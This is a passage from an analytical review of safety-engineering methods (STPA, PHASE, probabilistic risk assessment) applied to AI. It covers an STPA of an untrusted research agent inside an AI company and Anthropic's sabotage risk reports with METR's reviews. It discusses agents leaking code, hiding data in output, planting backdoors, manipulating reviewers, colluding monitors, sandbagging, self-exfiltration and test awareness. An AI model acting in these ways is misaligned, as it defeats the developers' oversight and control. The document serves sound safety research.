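The team had more detailed information on some systems than on others. For the sepsis alarm, Rismani met the developers once at the start and relied mainly on a published paper. She met two researchers on the insulin project monthly for eight months, and for the image generators she held eight interviews and a workshop with fifteen people. For each system the team drew three boundaries, usually around data preparation, model development and model use, which gave nine control diagrams.

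They turned what they learned into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which keeps STPA's four steps but adjusts each one. In the first step, analysts count losses of privacy, fairness or reputation as well as injuries. They also draw the system boundary around the process of building or using a model instead of around the model, because developers do not decide what it learns, as Khlaaf also argued.

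The second step allows for changing roles. The sepsis alarm advises doctors if they are free to ignore it, but controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it, whatever its official description. The same software can occupy different places on the map in two hospitals, and a mistaken alarm has different consequences in each.

In the third step, the team found three broad kinds of unsafe control action: malfunctions, poor design or misuse, and coordination failures, such as developers receiving incomplete safety requirements or having no time to meet them before a launch. Whether an action was unsafe often depended more on its social setting than on its timing. In the fourth step, the team added a type of loss scenario in which a model changes through retraining, an update or wider use, and the safeguards do not keep up.

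An audit of the sepsis alarm's model alone might find its accuracy acceptable, yet a baby could still die because a doctor trusted a wrong alert or misread a correct one. Analysts who also examine the doctor's role can trace the misdiagnosis to a gap in the training data, a fault in the model, the doctor's misunderstanding, or several of these.

Rismani and colleagues found the boundary hardest to draw for the image generator, the most general of the three systems. "Use of the demo" was too vague for them to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard. They narrowed the boundary to making and publishing one particular output, where people can control the request, the filter and the decision to publish. This supports the idea that analysts can study a general-purpose model by choosing one use, but doing so leaves the other uses unexamined.

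The guideline's worked example analyzes COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. One unsafe control action is that a judge enters incorrect information, and the hazard linked to it is that the judge misuses the system. The hazard nearly repeats the action, and the entry omits the conditions that make the action dangerous, which the *STPA Handbook* treats as essential. The two loss scenarios are more useful. In one, the judge may not know what data the software needs. In the other, the software returns a score without indicating the quality of the data, and a designer could add this missing feedback.

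The authors acknowledge other limits. STPA describes every relationship as control and feedback, which fits poorly when people decide together or influence each other informally. Different analysts may reach different results, and three cases cannot represent all of AI. The authors checked the hazards they had identified against published research and with experts, and they tried the guideline with students. But no independent team repeated the analyses to see what the authors had missed.

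None of these cases involved a system that resists people. The insulin algorithm comes closest because it acts without a person's approval and adapts as it works, but its hazards come from wrong doses. The authors say that none of their cases involves an "agentic AI", meaning a system that pursues goals through its own actions. They believe that PHASE could show where people lack control over such systems, and might identify some as uncontrollable, but they did not test this.

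### Proposals for systems that might escape control

*The role of the STAMP model in the emergence of AI perils* (Chatzimichailidou, Dokas and Guo, 2024), presented at MIT's 2024 workshop for STAMP users, proposed treating AI safety as a control problem. The slides link this view to the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, where loss of control was among the most extreme risks discussed. "Loss of control" had a much narrower meaning at the summit than in STAMP.

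They asked what the system is, what process needs controlling, who controls it and what those controllers are responsible for, which are the right questions for a first step. They planned to turn the answers into tools that regulators could use to assign responsibility for an AI system's decisions to particular organisations. The plan had a precedent, since Chatzimichailidou had earlier helped to bring STPA into Europe's risk management process for railways. But in the slides they only announced a series of projects and did not analyse an AI system.

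Koessler and Schuett's 2023 review includes a paragraph on applying STPA to loss of control. They thought STPA would probably help more with controlling AI systems than with aligning them, and imagined a company using it before training an unusually capable model. In their example, the system consists of the model, the hardware and software for training it, and the people involved. The loss is the model's escape from human control. The hazards include the model avoiding shutdown, copying or improving itself, gaining internet access and working with other models. Engineers, researchers and managers act as controllers alongside automatic mechanisms, and tests during training provide the feedback.

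This is the only one of these works that applies STPA to a system that resists correction, and it barely begins the third step. The authors suggest one general cause of unsafe control actions, that the model deceives or manipulates its controllers. Elsewhere they imagine a researcher who gives a model internet access after becoming convinced, over many conversations, that it is conscious. They do not draw the control structure or state the context in which any particular command becomes unsafe.

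Without that detail, "deception" covers problems that need different fixes. Suppose engineers fail to stop a training run after the model has begun to copy itself. The tests may have missed the copying because the model behaved differently during them, which is a failure of feedback. Or the tests may have shown the copying, and the model may have talked the engineers into continuing. Better tests would help in the first case but do little in the second, where the company might need someone with no contact with the model to make the decision. Koessler and Schuett left this analysis to the companies, or to outside researchers and consultants they might hire.

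## June 2025: an STPA of an AI research agent inside a company

Simon Mylius, an outside researcher, took up part of this analysis. He is a chartered engineer who worked for 13 years on safety-critical systems for hydrogen and high-voltage vehicles, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Simon Mylius* page. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied all four steps of the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. "Frontier AI" means the most capable models of the day.

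### The company as the system

The scenario comes from *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case*, which Korbak and colleagues published earlier in 2025. A language-model agent writes code and runs experiments for the company's developers. It can read and write files in a local code repository and browse the web. Some of the code contains valuable research secrets, and nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy. Mylius asks how that code could end up outside the company.

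The "AI control" in the sketch's title is a branch of AI safety research that designs safeguards to prevent harm even if an AI system is trying to deceive people. The term is narrower than "control" in STPA. Mylius uses STPA to examine a set of these safeguards, so he allows from the start that the agent may work against its overseers.

Mylius draws the system boundary around the whole company and leaves the internet outside. A table lists fourteen entities, including the developer who uses the agent, software that passes tasks and results around, a human reviewer who checks suspicious work, and a "blue team" that maintains the safeguards. Two AI monitors also rate how suspicious the agent's work looks. One is a weaker model that Mylius assumes cannot scheme. The other is another copy of the agent's model, which might collude with it. Mylius adds that where a safeguard depends on a model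 being unable to do something, evaluators can use STPA to identify what they need to test.

This boundary puts a hurried manager or a tired reviewer inside the system, so the analyst has to explain their decisions. The boundary in time is narrower, since Mylius covers only the period when the agent is in use and assumes that two teams have already built the safeguards and tested them with simulated attacks. If those tests were poor, this analysis would not show why.

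He lists six losses:

- unauthorised loss of intellectual property
- loss of research productivity
- loss of reputation
- financial loss
- a breach of the law or of a contract
- loss of the company's capacity to operate

The company is the stakeholder in all six losses. Mylius notes that a full analysis might add other people's losses, such as harm to national security. He then narrows the demonstration to the loss of intellectual property, which a dishonest employee could also cause. He therefore treats loss of control over the agent as a step toward theft. The company might regain control the same afternoon, so the case falls well short of the irreversible scenario in the *International AI Safety Report*.

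Mylius assumes that the company already has a threat model, a description of the attacks it fears, and takes 18 hazards from it. He publishes four: the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders, sets up unauthorised communication channels, hides sensitive data in harmless-looking output, or installs backdoors in the company's code or systems. He works on the first, which he inverts to get the constraint that the agent must not send sensitive data to outsiders.

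The *STPA Handbook* recommends that each hazard describe the state of the whole system without naming a component, but all four of Mylius's published hazards name the agent. With the company as the system, a hazard that followed the Handbook would be "sensitive data leave the company without authorisation". That would also cover a leak through one of the monitors or a member of staff, and hidden data and unauthorised channels could become sub-hazards of it. The existing wording focuses on the agent's misbehaviour, as the threat model did, so anything missing from the threat model is likely to be missing from the STPA.

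### From a late shutdown to its causes

In the second step, Mylius draws two control structures, one of the whole company and one showing the agent and its safeguards in more detail. He says that a real deployment would need a larger diagram that includes measures such as isolating the agent from other systems. He numbers at least 24 commands and publishes the third-step results for four of them, including the blue team's order to shut down the agent's deployment.

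| Type of unsafe control action | Mylius's entry for the shutdown order |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The blue team does not shut down the deployment when code is leaving the company |
| Given when it should not be | The blue team shuts down the deployment when no code has left |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The blue team delays the shutdown after an attempt to take code out |
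| Kept up too long or stopped too soon | The blue team keeps the deployment shut for too long after it has investigated and acted |

The false alarm and the overlong shutdown waste the company's research time. They may also affect the other two entries, because a team blamed for a false alarm has a reason to hesitate at the next alarm. Mylius does not pursue this connection. The last row omits the opposite mistake, ending a shutdown before anyone has fixed the problem. An analyst using the table on a real company would want to add it.

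Mylius follows the delayed shutdown into the fourth step. In his loss scenario, the blue team detects an attempt to take code out but puts off the shutdown because the company wants to finish high-priority research. He gives four causes:

- **Conflicting goals.** Rapid research progress competes with the security rules.
- **A flawed process model.** The blue team believes that it can let the agent finish its task safely if it watches more closely.
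- **Inadequate authority.** Security staff cannot enforce a shutdown when research leaders resist.
- **A miscalculation.** Decision-makers underestimate the damage from a theft compared with the cost of delay.

The agent keeps running under heavier monitoring, and the attempt succeeds. Mylius adds that the episode sets a precedent for overriding security rules when business priorities conflict with them.

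No equipment has failed, the monitoring has worked, and the team knows about the attempt. In Thomas's scheme this is class 1, an unsafe decision despite correct feedback, so a better monitor would not help. The company would need to change who makes the decision and what rule they follow.

The four causes fit two different scenarios. In one, the blue team has the power to stop the agent but wrongly judges that it can wait. A rule set in advance that any confirmed attempt triggers a shutdown would remove that judgement. In the other, the blue team wants to stop the agent and research leaders overrule it. A rule would then do little unless the team could enforce it against them. The Handbook warns that listing separate factors makes it easy to overlook how they combine, and two scenarios would have been clearer than one.

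The second story also depends on research leaders, who are not among the fourteen listed entities. Mylius mentions the company's senior leadership only later, as a possible extension of the scope. A manager's instruction to keep going is itself a command, and an analyst could examine it using the same four types. Mylius therefore probably found the commercial pressure by asking "what if this command comes too late?" and drawing on his knowledge of organisations, rather than by following arrows on his map.

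A late shutdown can have other causes, and Mylius says that each unsafe control action can have several. An alert might reach the blue team hours after the event, which is class 2 and calls for faster monitoring. A shutdown order given on time might stop only some copies of the agent, which is a failure to carry out a correct command. Mylius publishes one scenario for each of his four worked actions. He chose them to give a cross-section and doesn't claim they are the most important.

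The other three actions he works through are an ineffective reset of the agent's memory between tasks, a human review that misjudges malicious work as trustworthy, and the agent misusing file storage to keep information it should have lost. He finds ordinary weaknesses on the company's side: nobody checks that the reset has worked, nobody checks the reviewer's decisions, and the designers assumed that the agent would use storage only for its tasks.

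### Checking the entries against the Handbook

An unsafe control action must have five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and a link to a hazard. The delayed shutdown has all five, but its context, "after an attempt", sets no time limit. The Handbook's aircraft example leaves a blank for the number of seconds after which braking is too late, and someone has to fill it in before engineers can design to that limit. For the agent, the number would depend on how quickly data can leave the company, which Mylius does not estimate.

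Mylius lists the ineffective reset in the column for commands that a controller fails to give, but he writes that the software did send the reset instruction and that a bug then kept the reset from completing. In the Handbook's terms, this is a loss scenario in which a correct command is "improperly executed or not executed". It belongs in Thomas's class 3 or class 4, depending on whether the instruction reached the part that had to act on it.

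| Worked action | What the controller did | Result under the Handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed shutdown | The blue team gave the right order too late | An unsafe control action, lacking a time limit |
| Ineffective reset | The software gave the right order, and the reset failed | A correct command badly carried out |
| Misjudged human review | The software rightly asked for a review, and the reviewer approved malicious work | An unsafe control action by the reviewer, listed under the software |
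| Misuse of storage | The agent used storage for a forbidden purpose | An unsafe control action by the agent, listed under a different command |

This is partly a matter of classification, and Mylius still proposes a sensible fix, which is to verify that the reset worked. But the misplaced entry takes the place of the simplest failure, in which the software never orders a reset. The published table has no entry for that failure, so the analysis doesn't cover why it might happen. The misplaced entry could also be rewritten as a true unsafe control action, in which the software gives the agent a new task before anyone has confirmed that its memory is clear. That would lead directly to a requirement that the next task wait for confirmation.

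The misjudged review matters more for loss of control because the agent shapes the information its overseer acts on. Critics doubted that hazard analysis could handle such a process, but Mylius includes it and names the assumption that failed, that the reviewer would resist manipulation. If he had listed the reviewer as the controller, he could also have asked what happens when the reviewer gives no verdict, gives one late, or rejects harmless work.

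Mylius records the hazards linked to each action so that a company can decide what to fix first. Three of the four worked actions are linked to the same 12 of the 18 hazards, and the fourth, the misjudged review, is linked to 10. These links would barely help a company rank the four actions. A shorter list of hazards would not help much either, because most of the safeguards involved protect against nearly everything the agent might do. The ranking would have to come from judgements about severity or likelihood, which are outside STPA.

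### Whether STPA found what other methods miss

Mylius claims that STPA can identify causes that "may be missed by unstructured hazard analysis methodologies". His evidence is that his scenarios include causes that Korbak and colleagues had not made explicit. He acknowledges that their sketch "was not intended to be exhaustive", so they might have found those causes if they had tried to list everything.

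The study also had no control group. Mylius worked alone from the sketch, and nobody measured what a second careful reader would have added without STPA. A proper test would give the same company description to two groups of analysts with similar experience and equal time. One group would use STPA, and the other would hold the kind of workshop AI companies use now. Judges who did not know which group produced which list would then count the credible causes on each.

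Mylius calls some of the causes "novel", but they are new only in comparison with the sketch. Koessler and Schuett had already imagined a model talking a researcher into giving it internet access, and safety engineers have long known that commercial pressure erodes safety rules. Elsewhere Mylius is more modest, and thinks that other systematic methods might arrive at similar results. His example does support the claim that STPA makes an analyst consider people and organisations alongside software, which a team of machine learning researchers might not do unprompted.

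Evidence from outside AI is more extensive, but it has some of the same weaknesses. Mylius relies on a pilot at Google that Falzone and Thomas described in 2021, in which two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of a Google service. By his account, they found defects whose discovery at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for a small effort, but it is a judgement made after the incidents had happened. It also compares STPA with Google's earlier practice, not with two other engineers spending the same five months on another method. Thomas also helped to write the *STPA Handbook*.

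Google has kept using the method. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes an initial class of 40 staff in 2021, growing demand for training and Google's decision to write its own course. Google presumably thinks the method is worth the cost, since it has paid for several years of training. Its published examples concern ordinary software, such as an incident in which Google Maps showed the wrong names for cities, and not AI systems that resist people.

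Aviation provides a better comparison. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 experts from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian aviation authorities and the United Nations' aviation agency learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed by the standard methods. The organisers compared both sets of results with problems that had emerged in service, which neither group had known about. The experts using STPA found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked.

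The hidden problems served as an answer key, which Mylius's study lacks, but they also biased the comparison toward STPA. The standard process had already missed these flaws, which surfaced only in service, so the exercise could show STPA catching them but had little chance of showing the standard methods catching something STPA missed. The STPA users also had a facilitator and were re-examining systems that others had already analyzed. A second look with a familiar method might have found something too.

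Much of the rest is opinion. The key findings come from surveys of the participants and do not include how many flaws each method found or missed. Most participants believed STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, but they already knew what had caused the accidents. Thomas is again an author, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors at the FAA.

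Together, the pilot and the FAA project make it likely that STPA finds some real problems that established methods miss, at least where software and people interact, but they do not show that it finds more problems overall. This is consistent with Koessler and Schuett's report that the method may find different causes rather than more of them. Aviation is adopting STPA on roughly that basis. Thomas (2025), in *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance*, presents guidance for companies that already follow the usual civil aircraft processes to use STPA as a "supplemental lens". Mylius similarly suggests that AI developers use STPA to complement their existing processes or to check them for gaps.

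Neither body of evidence includes a controlled process that may be trying to defeat its controls. An aircraft's flaws don't change in response to analysts looking for them. How far the results apply to the agent is therefore unknown, and Mylius's four scenarios are too few to determine this.

### Building a safety case from the results

AI developers and researchers have become interested in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Industries such as rail and nuclear power have used them for decades. A safety case depends on its list of things that could go wrong, and Mylius argues that nobody can be highly confident in such a list without a systematic way to produce it. He therefore proposes building the argument from STPA's outputs, with one level of claims for each output. The table applies this pattern to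 the late shutdown, with illustrative evidence in the last row.

| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| System | The agent is safe to use for research work inside this company |
| Loss | The company will not suffer unauthorised loss of intellectual property |
| Hazard | The agent will not send sensitive data to outsiders |
| Control action | The blue team's power to shut down the deployment helps to prevent this |
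| Unsafe control action | The blue team will not delay a shutdown after an attempt |
| Loss scenario | Commercial pressure will not cause such a delay |
| Evidence | A signed rule gives the blue team the final decision, and it has used that power in drills |

Each claim rests on all the claims below it, so a full case would branch into many such chains. The main benefit is that if the company replaces a monitor, or an incident disproves an assumption, the safety team can find every claim that depended on it and revise those without starting again. In *STPA & AI Control*, a talk in March 2025, Mylius offered the method as a way for safety case writers to be confident that they have covered everything important.

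That confidence depends on every level being complete, but Leveson and Thomas claim completeness only for the four types of unsafe control action. If the company leaves out a loss, or the threat model leaves out a hazard, the structure of the argument will not reveal the gap.

The pattern also has no obvious place for a correct command that is badly carried out. It runs from control actions to unsafe control actions to loss scenarios, and Mylius's glossary defines a loss scenario only as a cause of an unsafe control action, although his main text also mentions improperly executed commands. An analyst following the pattern would have to leave out the failed reset or relabel it as an unsafe control action, as his table does. Adding a branch under each control action for correct commands that fail in execution would solve this.

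Evidence for the organisational claims is harder to produce than evidence that a reset function works, which the company can test repeatedly. The company can document the blue team's authority, but the claim concerns what managers will do when a valuable project is close to completion and a competitor is ahead. Drills help, and so would a record of real shutdowns that set the company back.

Mylius accepts that AI companies may never produce high-assurance safety cases, and cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks they are unlikely to. Even then, companies could share the loss scenarios with governments, which could base emergency plans and exercises on them. After an incident, investigators could start from the existing control structure and move straight to CAST, the companion method for analysing past accidents.

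### Objections to using it

Mylius expects AI companies to object that STPA is slow and bureaucratic. He replies that a team can start with the loss it cares about most and, in the third step, pursue only the unsafe control actions that lead to that loss. He cites the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which criticised safety paperwork that did not lead to action. His own demonstration follows this advice, covering one loss and one hazard out of 18. This saves only some of the work, since he says the team still needs a detailed control structure before it can narrow the analysis.

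He argues that the effort should match the severity of the harm, that defects become much more expensive to fix later in development, and that companies can reuse parts of an analysis for other products. His main example of an affordable start is Google's pilot. *STPA for program management* (2025), a set of slides, describes a smaller analysis of a programme, apparently at Google, that selects training materials on generative AI for staff. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, roughly 50 person-hours in total. That is modest, but the programme was simple and nobody in it was trying to deceive anyone. In AI, the map of teams and commands may be reusable after a change of model, but assumptions such as "this monitor cannot scheme" need checking each time.

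Mylius thinks language models could do some of the work, because STPA breaks the analysis into small, documented tasks that a person can check. He notes that Graydon and Lehman, who reviewed similar proposals in 2025, would treat such methods as experimental until research shows that they work. The company in his scenario does not trust its most capable model with its code, so it also has little reason to trust that model's account of how the safeguards might fail.

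Some critics would call the method subjective because it produces no numbers. Mylius replies that expert judgement may be the best tool when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. This reply does not address whether two competent teams would produce similar lists, a doubt Rismani and colleagues raised about their own analyses. No second team has checked Mylius's work the way the FAA's exercise checked the standard assessments.

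The hardest objection to dismiss is that STPA requires expertise. Mylius says that people can learn STPA because it is systematic, that courses and consultants exist, and that someone already working in system safety could become adequately familiar with it in a few weeks. But Thomas and Van Houdt write that STPA teams typically need an experienced and qualified facilitator, that success is limited without one, and that becoming qualified usually takes years of leading large projects.

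An audit described in *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) gives some support to their view. A government had paid for a multi-year effort to apply STPA to an information system whose failure would have serious consequences. The engineers were highly educated, experienced and talented, but the project was not producing the expected outcomes. The audit happened through luck and an influential insider who knew the method. The auditors used a worksheet based on J3307, a 2025 industry standard that sets out STPA's steps and expected deliverables. An AI company could use the same standard to check its own attempt, although Mylius thinks it is too early to set rigid rules for applying STPA to frontier AI.

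### The pilot Mylius recommends

Mylius asks any developer without a structured method to try STPA on one threat model. One or two people would learn the method, interview colleagues who know how the system works, and draw the control structure. They would then list the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios and compare them with the hazards the company's current techniques had found. The company would record the cost and count the new scenarios, weighted by severity, before deciding whether to continue. The comparison would provide some of the evidence his study lacks, especially if the people using STPA and those using the current techniques did not see each other's lists until the end.

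It is unclear whether any AI developer has run such a pilot. The Future of Life Institute's page quotes Mylius as saying that methods such as STPA are "largely absent from frontier AI development", but the page has no date. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which built on his study, applied three systems methods to a coding agent reconstructed from public materials, so it was not a developer's pilot either. Google trains its engineers in STPA and develops frontier models, so it has the staff to run one.

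A developer could also have run a pilot and kept it private. The regulators in the FAA project observed that when a more powerful method lacks official guidance, companies have little incentive to report the new safety concerns it reveals. An AI company that discovered its security staff could not enforce a shutdown would have even less reason to publish the result.

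## 2025 and 2026: other structured methods applied to loss of control

Four months after Mylius's study, Anthropic published an analysis of how its own models might work against the company, but it didn't use STPA. The probability-based method that a group at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment proposed in April 2025 didn't use STPA either.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), engineers estimate how likely each harmful sequence of events is and how bad its outcome would be. At a nuclear plant, for example, they work out which sequences could damage the reactor core and add safeguards where they matter most. Fault trees are one of the method's tools. PRA became prominent during the Apollo space programme.

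In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) apply this method to general-purpose models. They accept much of the criticism about failure rates and missing precedents, and compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

STPA starts from losses, but these assessors start from features of the AI system and its surroundings, in four categories:

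- capabilities, such as planning or acting without supervision
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in cybersecurity or biology
- affordances, meaning the access and resources the system has, such as tools or an internet connection
- impact domains, where the harm occurs: individuals, society or the biosphere

Each category is divided into groups. One group under capabilities, called agency, covers autonomy, situational awareness and persistence of intent. The assessor takes one item at a time, imagines it at the highest level plausible for that system while everything else stays the same, and asks what harm becomes possible. Assessors must consider harm from competence as well as from mistakes. This suits loss of control, because a system that resists shutdown is competently doing something unwanted.

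The assessor then traces a pathway from the feature to the harm. In one example, an outsider plants a misleading document in a collection that an AI system consults. The system takes in the document, retrieves it during a routine query and forwards private data to the wrong person. Assessors can also start from a harm and work backwards.

Wisakanto and colleagues think nobody can list every pathway, so they supply prompts instead. Their prompts for a system with strong reasoning abilities include three stages of losing control. At severity level 4 of 6, the system advances faster than people can oversee it and causes cyberattacks worldwide before someone shuts it down. At level 5, its pursuit of a goal becomes difficult to stop. At level 6, it manages to "robustly disempower humanity". Only level 6 clearly matches the irreversible scenario in the *International AI Safety Report*.

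The people who might intervene have no fixed place in these pathways. The late shutdown that Mylius analyzed would probably appear as a single step, "the company does not stop the agent in time", with one probability and without the separate causes he found. Wisakanto and colleagues knowingly give up depth on single pathways to cover more of them. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

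### Where the numbers come from

Assessors choose from nine likelihood levels, most of them ten times wider than the one before, instead of giving exact probabilities. Each estimate covers a set period, such as one or five years. Their evidence can include test results, trends in AI capabilities and expert judgement. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30 percent of attempts, an assessor could use that as partial evidence for one step. For steps that depend on how society responds, assessors usually rely on structured judgement. Team members estimate separately, compare their reasons, and adopt the highest estimate that remains after the discussion.

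To combine the steps, Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

They put no numbers into it. The table below adapts it to loss of control, using invented numbers. The low guesses are about a third of the middle guesses and the high guesses are about three times the middle ones, which is a mild disagreement about something nobody has observed.

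| Step, over one year | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system is able to operate outside its developer's control | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| It tries to, given that it is able | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| People cannot regain control, given that it tries | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Product | about 1 in 37,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 37 |
| Risk level for a global catastrophe (500 million deaths or more) | 7 | 8 | 9 |
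| Risk level for a severe accident (700 deaths or more) | 3 | 4 or 5 | 6 |

The highest product is a thousand times the lowest. The last two rows use the framework's own table, which converts likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. For a global catastrophe, the thousandfold difference raises the risk level only from 7 to 9. Even a likelihood between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million would still give a 6. This makes the rating less sensitive to bad guesses, but it also means that a developer who made such a catastrophe a thousand times less likely would see little change in the rating. The rating depends mostly on whether the assessor believes the outcome could be catastrophic.

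Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A system able to operate outside its developer's control may also be good at frustrating attempts to regain control, so estimates of the last step based on incidents with weaker systems will probably be too low. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider such dependence and suggest using Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how one probability depends on others, but assessors still have to estimate the probabilities.

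The framework's workbook also reports the highest risk level in a group of scenarios, so that averaging does not hide a serious scenario. But the highest of many uncertain estimates is likely to be too high, and a team that thinks of more scenarios will tend to report higher risk for the same system.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people are poor at telling small probabilities apart, that other assessors may not reproduce the results, and that nobody can properly check estimates of events that have never happened. Their paper contains no completed assessment of a real system. The workbook was an early version undergoing its first user tests, and the authors planned to publish case studies later.

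### Anthropic's nine pathways

Anthropic (2025) assessed a real system, Claude Opus 4, in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Claude Opus 4 was the company's most capable model when drafting began. The report was practice for an argument that Anthropic's safety policy would require for more capable future models.

Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk of autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It expects that any loss of control would come about through sabotage, but it also covers other catastrophes, and it leaves out cases where people's deliberate misuse plays the central part. It examines nine pathways:

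- widespread, deliberate underperformance on safety research
- targeted sabotage of particular safety research
- hidden weaknesses in code that could help later misaligned models
- tampering with the training data of later models
- leaks intended to damage the developer
- the model copying itself out of the company and operating on its own
- a lasting unauthorised deployment inside the company
- sabotage of research at other AI developers
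- sabotage of decisions within major governments

The argument begins with three general claims about Opus 4: it is unreliable on very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work; it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks; and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across interactions. Anthropic then states for each pathway how much reassurance comes from the model's abilities, its goals, the company's capacity to detect and respond, and anything particular to that pathway. It finds the general evidence strongly reassuring where harm would require long, reliable and undetected work, and less so where a single action would be enough.

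The claim about hiding rests partly on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete both an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without being caught. When Opus 4 reasoned at length before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. Anthropic warns that the model might have performed better with better prompting.

For each claim, Anthropic also asks whether deception by the model could have distorted the evidence. It thinks it very unlikely that Opus 4 was faking its unreliability, because earlier models were also unreliable and improved gradually. Faking would have required models to change quickly from being truly unreliable to being reliable and able to pretend otherwise. This is a serious attempt to deal with a system that may work against its controls, and it is more explicit than anything in Mylius's four scenarios.

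*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the risk is "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic was least able to rule out the pathway involving leaks, which is also the furthest from a direct catastrophe and the closest to the hazard that Mylius analysed. It gives no probability because it doesn't think anyone understands the pathways well enough to agree on one. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues chose the term "risk report" because "safety case" might imply that they had met a level of risk fixed in advance.

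Each of the three general claims supports the argument on many pathways. If Opus 4 could hide its actions, several of the nine pathways would become more dangerous at once, so the nine low-risk findings are weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be. Anthropic accepts that weakening any one of the argument's main supports could raise the risk substantially. The claim about long tasks was also bound to stop holding as models improved. Anthropic expected that models in the near future might be able to subvert many of the tests and safeguards it had relied on. It saw warning signs in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two newer models outside the report's scope that showed some awareness of being tested.

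### What the reviewers said

An internal team that looks for flaws in Anthropic's safety arguments reviewed the pilot, as did METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bowman and colleagues, both groups endorsed the risk assessment but doubted parts of the argument.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rates the claims one by one. METR had read the unredacted report, questioned staff and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. It agreed that each of the nine pathways contributed little risk. It only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals, because it thought Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not make obvious. Much of the evidence came from reading the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. Anthropic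 had disclosed that its training probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information there, and said it had moved away from this in newer models. METR still considered such hidden misalignment unlikely in Opus 4 and did not think it led to significant sabotage risk.

METR also found it unclear which evidence mattered most. It wanted Anthropic to identify the results that would have changed the conclusion if they had been different. The layered safety case that Mylius proposed would make it easier to see which evidence matters most.

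The review improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3, although some of those are new. Bowman and colleagues say the whole exercise led them to substantially revise their threat models and change some training practices. But nobody attached a number to "very low", so one reader could take it to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000, and both could agree with the conclusion.

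Anthropic continued the practice in 2026 with a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised version of 3 March. Anthropic gave METR five passages that it had withheld from the public, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). METR (2026) separately reviewed the section of Anthropic's broader February 2026 Risk Report on catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development.

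In these reviews, METR checked a developer's argument about its own model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR made the assessment itself. Between 16 February and 16 March, it examined the risks from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concentrated on "rogue deployment", which roughly means agents running without their developer's authorisation. This setting is close to the one Mylius had to reconstruct from a published sketch.

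### Why cyber misuse is easier to quantify

Other researchers want more numerical estimates than Anthropic was willing to give. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that such estimates make it easier to compare scenarios and find the steps where AI adds the most risk, though they are only as valid as their assumptions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a "critical need" for models that trace a path from an AI capability to a harm and assign a probability to each step. Such a model could estimate, for example, the chance that a system causes more than a given amount of damage by a given date.

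*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) demonstrates its method on cyberattacks that people carry out with the help of AI. Cybercrime suits quantitative risk modeling for several reasons. Attacks happen constantly, so analysts have cases to start from and can treat AI as changing an existing rate. Security specialists have catalogued the stages of an attack in detail, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend one such catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK, as a source of hazards. Testers can measure how much an AI model helps at a given stage, and the attackers' motives, such as money, are familiar.

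Loss of control has none of these advantages. The critics' points about missing records and unpredictable goals apply to it, and the system may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. This is less of a concern when testers measure how much a model helps a criminal, although a model could still hide its abilities.

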